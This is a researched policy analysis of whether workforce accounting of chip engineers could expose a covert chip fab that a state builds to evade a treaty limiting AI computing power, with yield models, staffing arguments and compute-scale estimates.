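# How many engineers a secret chip fab would need to make AI chips that matter, and whether counting engineers would reveal it

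## What a secret chip fab is and how counting engineers might expose it

A fab, or fabrication plant, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Developers train the most capable AI systems on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, and only a few fabs can make the advanced silicon inside them. If governments agreed to limit the computing power used for AI, they would need to know about every such fab. A government that wanted to escape the limit could try to build a secret fab, meaning one that it runs without declaring it, even though the agreement requires it to.

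A secret fab would need engineers who know how to run an advanced fab, and they are scarce. So another government might look for the engineers instead of the building. It would estimate how many chip engineers the suspected country has, count the ones in declared jobs, and try to find out where the rest work. This could work only if the fab needs more engineers than could go missing from the count unnoticed.

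### Why a limit on AI has to reach the fabs

It is hard to tell from outside how much computation a rival has put into an AI model. Chips are easier to track because they are physical, expensive and made in few places. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a treaty based on tracking chips, led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs) and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, and is used to add up chips of different kinds. To enforce these limits, member states would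 find existing chips, track new ones as fabs produce them, and check what the chips are doing.

Enforcing the agreement depends heavily on tracking new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that if every new chip goes straight into a monitored facility, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins. With a secret fab, one search would not be enough. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a proposed US-China deal, cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the plan, that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be a fixed stock unless a secret fab added to it every month.

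Inspectors also couldn't count on finding the chips later, once they were in use. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips and their supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many small sites.

For known fabs, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists on-site inspections, limits on critical equipment and materials, and shutdowns that outsiders can confirm from satellite images and electricity use. It also lists surveillance for the construction of new fabs, which is the measure relevant to a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten think an advanced fab is too large and complex to build covertly today, and that this will probably stay true for some years. They expect it to become less true as the computing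 power needed for a violation falls. Their argument is about the plant's size and complexity in general, not its staffing. It also concerns frontier chips, while a state in a hurry might settle for worse chips and make more of them.

No agreement with rules of this kind is in force in December 2026. The closest thing to a general AI treaty is a convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. Twenty-one parties have signed it, but China has not. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page shows one ratification, by the European Union, and no date of entry into force.

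The United States and China have made two small commitments on AI. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither commitment covers chip production. The United States restricts which chips China may buy, but these export rules are unilateral and give nobody the right to inspect a Chinese fab.

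An agreement does not look close either. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reported that President Trump had rejected a slowdown, and that even the executive who proposed one conceded that a verifiable US-China limit might be out of reach. Britain wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027, but the four guardrails in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) do not cover chip production. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that Britain needs the US and China on board. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They want the measures ready in case it appears, and a secret fab would be a problem in that same hypothetical future.

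### One wafer's way through the fab

The easiest way to see why a fab needs so many kinds of engineer is to follow a single wafer through it. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) describes the basic steps, which have not changed since.

The wafer arrives as a disc of extremely pure, smooth silicon, typically 300 millimetres across. The fab also needs a set of photomasks, plates that carry the chip's pattern much as a stencil would. Designers draw that pattern for one particular manufacturing process, using rules that the fab supplies. (Processes go by names such as "7 nm". The number once referred to a physical dimension on the chip and now only marks a generation.)

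First a machine deposits a thin layer of insulator, metal or semiconductor on the wafer. To pattern the layer, another machine coats it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light, and a photolithography machine shines ultraviolet light onto the photoresist through a photomask. Developing the photoresist leaves gaps in it where the pattern requires them. An etching machine eats away the material under the gaps, and a wash removes the remaining photoresist, leaving the pattern in the material.

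An ion implanter drives foreign atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. When the surface becomes uneven, a polishing machine grinds it flat in a chemical slurry. The fab also cleans the wafer repeatedly, with chemicals, plasma, jets or sound waves, because a stray particle can ruin a circuit. Measuring tools check the wafer throughout the process so that the fab can catch flaws early instead of continuing to work on silicon that is already scrap.

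This cycle builds the transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. The fab then repeats much of the cycle to add layers of metal wiring that connect the transistors, and finishes with a protective coating that has openings for outside connections. The whole process takes hundreds of steps. Automated handlers move the wafer between machines, and people rarely touch it.

Making a chip takes so many steps that each one must be nearly perfect. Suppose a process has 500 steps and each leaves 99.9% of the dies, the separate rectangles of circuitry on the wafer, undamaged. About 61% of the dies would survive the whole process. If each step left 99% undamaged, fewer than 1% would survive. This is a simplification, because real flaws are not spread evenly over the steps. The share of dies that work is called the yield, and it depends largely on the defect density, the average number of fatal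 flaws per square centimetre of wafer.

After the last step, the wafer usually travels to a different plant. There a saw cuts it into dies, testers discard the bad ones, and the good ones are packaged and tested a final time at extreme temperatures and voltages. Packaging an AI chip takes substantial work because the accelerator die, which does the computing, has to sit beside stacks of fast memory on a shared base. An H100 has one accelerator die and five or six memory stacks. A secret fab that made perfect accelerator dies would still need somebody to supply the memory and put the parts together before it had AI chips.

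### The people along the way

Machines carry and process the wafers, so engineers mostly keep the hundreds of process steps from drifting out of specification. For example, they might have to find out why dies near the edge of the wafer have started to fail.

A yield engineer sees this first, in the test results. Yield engineers find out why dies fail and trace the cause to a step or a machine. Here, the dead dies form a ring around the wafer's edge, and by comparing wafers that went through different machines, the engineer finds that one etching step is cutting too shallow at the rim. Process engineers set and adjust the recipe for one kind of step, so the one responsible for etching may change the gas mixture, the pressure or the time. If the recipe is fine but a part inside the machine has worn down, the problem goes to an equipment engineer, who keeps the machines for a step running and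 within specification. Technicians do most of the hands-on work, such as opening the machine, replacing the part, cleaning the chamber and running the checks before production restarts. Other technicians look after the building, with its filtered air, pure water and dangerous gases.

An etching engineer cannot simply swap places with a colleague in photolithography. Each kind of step has its own physics and machines, and much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which is know-how gained by practice that isn't written down. Grunewald and Phenicie treat tacit knowledge as a separate input to chipmaking. They note that a state can license, reverse-engineer or steal explicit knowledge, but tacit knowledge takes years of experience. A state can train its own people over those years or recruit experienced engineers from abroad.

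The best reason to think counting engineers might work is that anyone with years of experience in an advanced fab has almost certainly spent those years on the payroll of one, and few such fabs exist.

Deciding whom to count is harder than the three job titles suggest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied 3,441 American job postings in semiconductor manufacturing from January 2023 to April 2025 and found 85 occupations, of which engineers and technicians were the most common. For production-line work, CSET found that formal education was often not the bottleneck, and that job-specific skills and a willingness to stay in demanding conditions also mattered. University records would therefore miss a good part of a fab's workforce, though they should cover engineers better.

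### Counting the engineers

Workforce accounting compares the number of chip engineers a country should have with the number in declared jobs. An analyst starts from the last reliable count, adds the engineers whom universities and companies have trained since then and those who have arrived from abroad, and subtracts those who have left the country or retired. The analyst then subtracts the number in declared jobs to find how many are unaccounted for. For example, a hypothetical country might have had 40,000 chip engineers, trained 6,000 more, gained 1,000 from abroad, lost 2,000 to other countries and seen 3,000 retire, which should leave 42,000. If its declared employers have 41,200, then 800 are unaccounted for. They might be in a secret fab, but they might also have moved into software or other work, or the gap might be a counting error.

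Scher and Thiergart describe similar bookkeeping for chips, called "compute accounting", in which a data centre accounts for enough of its chips' working hours that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Engineers are harder to account for than chips because they change careers.

Proposals for verifying AI agreements already rely on people, but mostly in ways other than counting them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies among their six layers of verification. They say it is unclear how effective any of the three would be. Whistleblowing, for instance, depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Workforce accounting has the advantage that nobody in the secret fab has to talk, because it relies on their absence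 from somewhere else. The most similar measure in existing proposals is "researcher employment monitoring", which Koopmanschap and Barten found in two of the eight proposals they compared.

Since every count contains errors, a few missing engineers mean nothing. The detection threshold is the smallest number of missing engineers that workforce accounting can tell from counting error, at stated rates of false alarm and missed detection. A false alarm is an accusation against a country that has no secret fab, and a missed detection is silence about one that does. A government that wants fewer false alarms has to ignore larger gaps, which raises the threshold. (The formula for it comes with the evidence on counting errors.)

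The minimum crew is the fewest people who could run a secret fab that meets a given target for computing power. If this crew is larger than the detection threshold, counting can expose the fab. If it is smaller, counting alone cannot, although a whistleblower or a satellite still might. The comparison uses the minimum because a larger crew would leave a larger gap and be easier to detect.

However, the two numbers have to refer to the same people. A plumber who keeps the water running in a secret fab could come from any chemical plant, and a count of chip engineers would not show that the plumber was missing. Even a clear gap in the count would show only that people are missing, not where they are or what they are making. Inspectors and intelligence agencies could use it as a reason to start a search.

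The amount of computing power that would matter sets the number of working dies the fab must make. That number and the yield determine how many wafers it must start each month. Wafer starts and the number of process steps then determine how many machines the fab needs and how many engineers to look after them. A crew with little experience takes longer to reach a usable yield, and the fab may also need outside specialists to install and repair its equipment. Whether a count would reveal these people depends on the quality of the country's records and the size of its declared chip industry, because the same percentage error hides more people in a larger workforce. The risk of exposure also depends on how long a crew of a given size can keep a secret.

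The three production targets are 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, each made over three years. The smallest is 625 times the number Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. It is also about the number of chips in the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably find, by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. A crew that spends most of the three years learning to make working chips has little time left to make many. A government that counts engineers every year also gets more than one chance to notice that some are missing.

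## The case that a useful secret fab needs too many people to hide

The optimistic view is that a state cannot staff a useful secret fab without taking so many scarce engineers from their ordinary jobs that other governments would notice. Scher and Thiergart come closest to holding this view. They list "tracking of relevant personnel" among their measures for verifying an AI agreement. They estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and say that building state-of-the-art domestic chip production "would be very difficult without these people". Governments could therefore check that these experts are not working on a covert national project. Scher and Thiergart think states could have such checks running in under a year.

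Scher and Thiergart give the idea only three sentences. They do not say what the checks would be, or how many of the experts make chips rather than design them or train AI models. They rate the measure's feasibility as high, meaning only that they see no major technological obstacle. The rating doesn't measure how often the checks would catch a violation. The ratings also assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them.

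A fuller version of the argument has five steps:

1. An advanced fab needs many kinds of specialist at the same time.
2. Few people have enough experience in each specialty.
3. Colleagues, employers and recruiters know who these people are and roughly where they work.
4. When such people move to a secret fab, they therefore leave gaps that somebody can notice.
5. Each person who joins the project is also one more person who might reveal it.

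### Many specialties, few people in each

A fab that does all but one kind of step well still produces unusable chips. Engineers can't easily switch specialties, so the state has to hire people in each one, including the one where they are hardest to find.

Recruiting from many specialties also gives a verifier more chances to detect the fab. Suppose the fab draws on ten specialties, and there is a 20% chance that somebody notices the departures from any one of them. If those chances were independent, the chance of somebody noticing departures from at least one specialty would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The real figure would be lower, because a government that carefully hides its recruitment of lithography engineers is probably careful with the others too. The 20% is invented, but whatever the chance for each specialty, the overall chance of detection rises as the fab draws on more of them.

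The size of each specialty is harder to establish. Baker and colleagues describe a parallel in hardware security, the study of how to attack and protect chips. One academic told them that the United States has maybe a handful of groups doing very good offensive research, and that these groups know each other. The same academic put the whole American field at 100 to 200 people, including graduate students. A second academic counted at least 200 serious researchers in Europe. Baker and colleagues infer that a verifier might be able to identify most of the leading researchers and give them a chance to report violations.

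With a group that small, a verifier could work from a list of names. But fab engineers may not be nearly as rare. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced chipmaking, has around 100,000 employees, and its etching engineers almost certainly don't all know each other. The argument is more plausible for narrower kinds of experience. For example, a country might have many people who can keep an etching machine running but few who have taken a new manufacturing process from its first wafers to a usable yield.

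### How an absence would show

An engineer with ten years in an advanced fab has a personnel file and is known to former colleagues and probably a few recruiters. Some also have patents or conference papers. If one such engineer disappeared from the industry, that would be weak evidence of a secret fab, since engineers retire, fall ill or move into software. The evidence would be stronger if a lithography engineer, two etching engineers and a yield engineer all left declared fabs within a few months and nobody in the industry knew where they had gone.

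Baker and colleagues suggest checks of this sort for a whistleblower programme in which a state would send relevant employees to meet the verifier in private. To guard against the state sending the wrong people, the verifier could look at publication records and social media, test whether each person knows what the job requires, and ask whether the number of employees is normal for the role. Checking the numbers would also be useful for fabs. If a declared fab listed 60 etching engineers and similar fabs managed with 40, the extra 20 might be working somewhere else.

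Another idea close to workforce accounting appears in a footnote in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). The more money and skilled labour a country puts into known chip production, the less it has left for secret production. A verifier might therefore be able to estimate roughly how much the country could be hiding, even though secret production could make an accounting based on known chips misleading.

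That reasoning lets a verifier limit how many engineers a secret fab could have without finding any of them. If the hypothetical country with 42,000 chip engineers needed at least 41,000 to achieve the known output of its declared fabs, at most 1,000 would be available for a secret fab, whatever the payrolls showed. But it is hard to know the minimum number of engineers the declared fabs would need. Harack and colleagues expect only approximate estimates, and their footnote has no figures.

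### More people, more possible sources

Baker and colleagues argue that verification through personnel works because a secret shared by many people is hard to keep. To show how large such groups are, they count the contributors developers have named for well-known AI models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These people built AI models, so the counts don't show how many people a fab would need.

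Their list of who would know about a large undeclared stock of AI chips is more useful here. Besides AI researchers, it includes the officials who ordered the violation, construction and maintenance workers, suppliers' staff, and finance, procurement and legal staff. It does not mention process or equipment engineers, but a secret fab would have most of the same supporting roles, so the people who could expose it would outnumber its engineers.

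In normal chipmaking practice, many people in a company would also know about a change to an existing chip's design, according to an interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing. Software enforces approvals, several layers of staff sign off, and tests check for physical anomalies. A state could run a secret fab with fewer sign-offs, though it would presumably catch fewer mistakes.

The chance of a leak grows with the size of the crew. If each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of revealing the project, independently of everyone else, a crew of 100 would have a 26% chance of at least one leak over three years, and a crew of 1,000 would have a 95% chance. That leak rate is made up, and the true rate could be much lower because a state would choose its crew for loyalty and watch them closely. The record of past secret programmes is better evidence.

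Trying to hide a project can increase the number of people who know about it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre under water to avoid satellites. Few companies have done such work, so the state might have to bring one in, and that company's employees would also be possible sources. A fab in an unusual place would probably need specialist builders too.

### What the verification studies conclude about secret fabs

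Scher and Thiergart write that "covertly building a chip supply chain appears very difficult" and that international rules and whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect it. They also suggest using satellite images, spies and interviews with fab employees. But much of their confidence comes from the equipment a fab needs. Fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips, and they depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns and come only from the Dutch company ASML. They think tracking such equipment would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years, unless other ways of making chips become viable. They particularly worry that highly capable AI could help a state find one.

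Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with a similar division of labour. They would track new chips through the concentrated supply chain, and use whistleblowers mainly as one of several ways to find existing chips.

Harack and colleagues also mention tracking lithography machines as a way to identify every relevant fab. Their short discussion of the chip supply chain covers equipment and materials but not staff, and leaves the details to other publications. They are much more pessimistic about monitoring relevant personnel, which they call likely infeasible. Even if a state shows a verifier what a known team does, it can hardly show that no other team exists. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are also weak, because the state can pick loyal staff and keep anyone who has seen a violation away from the verifier. They assume that whistleblowing can help in open settings such as academic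 research, but not with secret government projects.

A verifier has some hope of keeping up with the group of people able to run an advanced fab, because that group needs tacit knowledge and so grows slowly. Harack and colleagues argue that it is extremely difficult to account for every human who could know a given fact. That is true of facts because one person can tell another in a minute, but tacit knowledge doesn't spread that way. Baker and colleagues rate AI researchers as only somewhat specialised, partly because many people can gain AI expertise. Far fewer can get experience in an advanced fab.

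This answer does not make whistleblowers more likely to come forward. It also leaves the practical problem, raised by Harack and colleagues, that a state may regard even the home or workplace addresses of important personnel as a security matter. A verifier who asks for a list of where every lithography engineer works may not get it.

### A large crew and a rare crew

The crew of a secret fab could be large without its members being rare, or the reverse, but people often run the claims about size and rarity together. Scher and Thiergart address rarity when they estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts have certain skills. Baker and colleagues measure size by counting the contributors to one project, Gemini.

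A larger crew leaves a bigger gap in the national total. In the country with 42,000 chip engineers, a crew of 600 would be 1.4% of the total, while a crew of 100 would be about 0.24%, which would be very hard to see. Suppose that only 80 people in the country have ever brought an advanced process to a usable yield, and that the secret fab needs eight of them. Those eight are 10% of their group whether the crew is 600 or 100. More importantly, 80 people are few enough for a verifier to ask after each by name, which isn't possible with 42,000. The need for such rare specialists could therefore expose a fab even if its crew turned out to be small.

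Eight missing specialists would still be weak evidence at first, because a few retirements could explain their absence, so the verifier would have to follow up each name. Even a large crew might include no rare specialists, because a country with a big chip industry might have thousands of suitable engineers in every specialty. Nobody would then notice that particular engineers were missing, and the verifier would have to rely on the total count and on leaks.

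### What would have to be true

Rarity can expose the fab only if at least one essential specialty is small and the state can't secretly train new people for it. The verifier also needs good records, from the start of the agreement or earlier, of who the specialists were before any disappeared. The specialists must be away from their declared jobs long enough for somebody to notice. Innocent disappearances must be uncommon enough, or easy enough to explain, that disappearances into the fab stand out.

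The size of a secret fab's workforce would expose it only if the smallest useful workforce is above the detection threshold, or so large that somebody talks despite the vetting. The workforce also has to stay that large as AI takes over engineering work, a trend that Baker and colleagues think could weaken personnel-based verification of AI development. Another government then has to learn of the fab, through a count or a leak, and be convinced it exists before the three years are up and the chips are made.

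## The case that a small crew could go unnoticed

The opposite view is that a secret fab could be so small, in a country with so many chip engineers, that nobody would notice its crew was missing. Among published work on verification, *How to Catch a GPU* comes closest to this view, though still not very close. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively conceals its facilities, other governments can't be fully confident of finding those holding 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They add that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

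However, their doubts apply only to data centres, which can run without anyone who knows how to etch silicon. Even if covert fabs become feasible, they expect such fabs to be larger and easier to find than the secret data centres that would matter by then.

Koopmanschap and Barten list "researcher employment monitoring" as a way to find hidden facilities, but they rate it only as part of a group that includes building permits, sales records and company documents. Their appendix examines satellites, aircraft and electricity records in detail, but not employment monitoring. They don't consider monitoring chip engineers, so their doubts about finding data centres are weak evidence on whether counting engineers would reveal a fab.

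Other studies contain parts of the argument. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ways a state might defeat each detection method. They suggest secrecy and "minimizing organisation size" against whistleblowers, and making chips locally or using older ones against customs records. A small secret fab would combine a small organisation with local production, but Wasil and colleagues discuss hidden data centres and don't put the two together. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers undeclared fabs as a theoretical possibility. Baker would look for them through national surveillance, suppliers' sales and inspections of suspicious sites, and doesn't propose counting staff.

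None of these works argues that a small crew could escape a count of engineers, so the full argument below is a reconstruction. A state that doesn't need its fab to make a profit can accept low output, poor yield and high costs, so the fab can run with far fewer people than a commercial one. If the state also has a very large chip industry, it can recruit those people from the many engineers who change jobs every year anyway.

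### What a state can give up

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains that a cutting-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars and needs hard-to-replicate know-how to reach "economically viable yield levels". A state could accept yields that aren't economically viable. If it scrapped four dies out of five, it would still have the fifth, whereas a company with that yield would probably lose its customers to a competitor.

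A secret fab could need far fewer engineers if it accepted low output. A commercial fab runs day and night because its machines are too expensive to leave idle. A week has 168 hours and an engineer works about 40 of them, so filling one post around the clock takes just over four people. A state willing to leave machines idle could fill the post with one person working a single shift. The actual reduction in staff would be smaller, because some wafers spoil if they wait too long between steps and some machines need attention even when idle.

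A secret fab could also do less varied work than contract chipmakers, which produce many customers' designs and keep developing new processes. It could make a single design for three years, on a process that engineers elsewhere in the country have already developed.

Poor yield is a more complicated concession, because the fab has to process more wafers to make up for the dies that fail. A simple model shows the trade-off:

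crew = F + v × W

W = D / (n × y × m)

F is the number of engineers the fab needs no matter how few wafers it makes. W is wafer starts per month, and v is the number of extra engineers for each additional wafer start. D is the number of working dies the state wants, n is the number of dies on a wafer, y is the yield, and m is the number of months the fab spends in production.

At a yield of 20%, the fab must start four times as many wafers as at 80%. For the target of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the fab may need so few wafers that quadrupling the number hardly changes the size of the crew. The target of 1,000,000 requires a hundred times as many dies, so the same poor yield could require a factory several times as large and many more people to run it. Only a state with a small target can therefore employ fewer yield engineers without needing many more workers elsewhere.

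F doesn't fall when output does, because even a tiny fab needs someone in every specialty, and probably a second person in each to cover illness. The small-crew argument depends on F being low, and none of the works above estimates it.

The state could also use an older process that more of its engineers know how to run. Each die would then do less computing, so D would rise. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly covers this case, since it defines advanced chips as those made on a 28 nm process or better, which includes processes far older than the H100's.

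China's support for the electronics company Huawei suggests that a state will pay heavily for its own chips. According to Business Recorder's *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023), an American industry association said Huawei was receiving an estimated $30 billion in state funding, had acquired at least two fabs and was building three more. But Huawei has products to sell and wants chips in volume, so its fabs don't show that a state would tolerate a small, wasteful one.

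Those fabs didn't stay anonymous either. The association suspected that Huawei was using other companies' names, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* listed the companies. A letter from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited Chinese media reports that described three chip companies as pillars of Shenzhen's semiconductor plans. Outsiders could link these companies to Huawei without counting any engineers.

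### Why the size of the industry matters

Whether a small crew could go unnoticed also depends on the size of the country's chip industry. Suppose a secret fab needs 200 engineers, and 10% of the country's chip engineers change jobs or leave the industry in an ordinary year. Both figures are invented, but at any fixed turnover rate, 200 engineers are a smaller share of the ordinary movement in a larger industry.

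| Chip engineers in the country | Crew of 200 as a share of them | Engineers who move in an ordinary year | Extra moves if the rate rises from 10% to 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| 42,000 | 0.5% | 4,200 | 420 |
| 400,000 | 0.05% | 40,000 | 4,000 |

In the smallest country, recruiting the whole crew in one year would double the usual number of moves. In the largest, a slightly busier job market would move twenty times as many people as the secret fab would. China is much closer to the largest case. (Estimates of its workforce come later, with the errors in them.)

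Two recent studies apply the same reasoning to AI researchers, who are few. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that relatively few people can meaningfully advance frontier AI, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the relevant population at thousands or tens of thousands, which limits how many people a verifier would need to monitor. By the same logic, secret recruitment should be less conspicuous in a larger pool, though neither study draws that conclusion about chip engineers.

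Two Chinese projects suggest how a large industry can staff a secretive one, although both make lithography machines, not chips. In July 2026, Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* that a little-known state company called Aishengna had begun mass production. Aishengna was founded in 2023 with about $1 billion in capital and has no website. According to Potkin's source, it took in teams from two existing lithography firms. An analyst who saw those engineers move could easily have mistaken this for an ordinary reorganisation. However, corporate and recruitment records showed that Aishengna shared an address with one of the two firms.

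The other project is more secret. *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, 2025) describes a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen where former ASML engineers built a prototype EUV machine. Some had recently retired, and recruits worked under false names. ASML could do little to track its former employees, partly because of European privacy laws.

Retired engineers who secretly return to work are especially hard to detect by workforce accounting, because the count has already subtracted them and their return leaves no gap. The Shenzhen project also had about 100 recent graduates taking lithography machines apart. A count that started from people with jobs in the industry would miss them too, though one that included new graduates might not.

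However, the Shenzhen project is poor evidence that a small crew is enough. Reuters' sources thought the work would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans, and the wider effort involved thousands of engineers at companies and research institutes across China. The prototype had not produced a working chip when Reuters reported on it. The project became public because people who knew about it talked.

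### States with and without an advanced chip industry

A state that already makes advanced chips could staff a secret fab with engineers who have already run a suitable process together, and train others to replace them in its declared fabs. China could do this with engineers from SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker that produces 7 nm-class chips, including an AI accelerator for Huawei, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

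It may also be hard to tell from records which fab an engineer works in. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC fabs joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. They effectively operate as one fab, but American export rules treat them as two, restricting one and allowing the other to import tools for older processes. If inspectors relied on records that separate fabs in this way, they might count engineers in the wrong building.

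But Baker points out that a state with its own industry could under-report what a declared fab produces, or hide extra machines inside one, instead of building a secret fab. The engineers would stay in their declared jobs, so nobody would be missing from a count. A secret fab makes most sense if inspectors are watching the declared fabs too closely for either to work. Inspectors with that much access could probably also get good staff records, so the state would be most tempted to build a secret fab when a count was most likely to expose it.

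A state without an advanced chip industry would have a much harder time hiding a small crew. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that a fab needs complete, qualified production lines, service engineers, spare parts and continual process adjustment. The state would have to get all of this from abroad, along with most of its experienced engineers. If it recruited them from Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere, each country's losses might be too small to notice. But 200 experienced fab engineers arriving in a country with no advanced fab would be conspicuous.

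Such a state would probably do better to smuggle finished chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The smallest production target is about 1.5% of that median. An agreement that tracked every new chip would make smuggling harder, but probably not as hard as building a fab from nothing. The small-crew argument therefore applies mainly to the few states that already make advanced chips, especially China.

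### Conditions for the argument to work

This argument holds only if F is below the detection threshold for that country and the verifier relies on total numbers. If the verifier instead tracks rare specialists by name, a large industry does not hide their departure. The state would then need enough people in even its scarcest specialty that a few could leave unnoticed, or to train new ones in secret.

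The small crew also has to reach a usable yield early enough to leave time for production. In Potkin's article, JP Morgan analysts caution that making a handful of lithography machines is different from making ones that perform reliably over thousands of wafer runs. Similarly, a fab crew that can produce one working accelerator die may still be unable to produce 10,000.

A small output also has to be worth the risk. That could become more likely over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents three years from now could do what would take 270,000 today. An agreement that also restricted AI research would slow this decline.

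AI could also let a fab run with fewer engineers. Scher expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research and notes that they are much harder to detect than human researchers. Scher doesn't discuss fab staff, but much of a yield engineer's work is looking for patterns in test data, which AI might take over. Replacing worn parts would be harder to automate, so the fab would still need technicians, but a count of engineers would not include them.

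## How much computing power would matter, and how many wafers it takes

All three production targets are small next to the world's stock of AI chips. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large AI data centres, some still under construction, had a combined computing power of about 12 million H100e in July 2026. That was roughly 27% of the world's AI computing power, so the total would have been about 44 million. Figures from the end of 2025 give the same total. Epoch AI equates 660,000 H100e with about 3% of the stock at that time, or about 22 million in total. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, 22 million would become 44 million in seven months.

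Growth may have slowed a little. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a roughly sixfold surge in 2023. At either rate, the world's stock in early December 2026 is probably between 60 and 75 million H100e. If it is 65 million, the target of 10,000 H100e is about 0.015% of the stock, 100,000 is 0.15%, and 1,000,000 is 1.5%.

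The same amounts are larger relative to China's own stock. Bogaart and colleagues say that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about two million H100e at the end of 2025, so a secret fab that made a million would have increased that stock by about half.

### Data centres and training runs

What a government could do with the chips depends more on how their computing power compares with that of a single large data centre. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They used the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then checked which chips Huawei was selling when each building opened. They estimated 81,000 H100e,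 with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000, which probably makes the site one of the largest in China. The largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has 1.1 million H100e, about 14 times as much.

A state that made 10,000 H100e would therefore have less than 1% of Colossus 2's current computing power. With 100,000, it could fill a data centre slightly larger than one of China's biggest, and with a million it would nearly match Colossus 2's current capacity.

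Developers now rarely publish how much computation they use to train their best models. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, say only that training one takes tens of thousands of AI chips. Cottier and Bye count each of Nvidia's recent chips as about 2.5 H100e, so a run on 50,000 of them would use 125,000 H100e. The target of 100,000 H100e is therefore about the size of a frontier training run in 2026.

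Without an agreement, 100,000 H100e would soon be too few for a frontier training run. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computation used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by about 70. A fab that took three years to produce 100,000 H100e would therefore have enough chips only for a run that was at the frontier when it started. If an agreement had stopped everyone else in the meantime, that could still be enough to take the lead.

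The smallest target also looks more serious under a strict agreement. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 H100e would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, in about three days. In 100 days they would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat more than the usual outside estimates for GPT-4. Training methods have improved since GPT-4's release in 2023, so the resulting model should be considerably better.

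Chips from a secret fab would probably also be easier to find once in use than the same amount of computing power from Nvidia. Koopmanschap and Barten's satellite limit of about 10,000 H100e is really a limit of 10 megawatts, and Huawei's chips use more electricity for the same work. The Horinger site has 286 megawatts of capacity in four buildings, one of which was not yet running. If the buildings have about equal capacity, the site needs about 2.6 kilowatts per H100e, so 10,000 H100e of Huawei chips would need about 26 megawatts. The state could still split the chips among several smaller sites, but that would make training slower and harder to organise.

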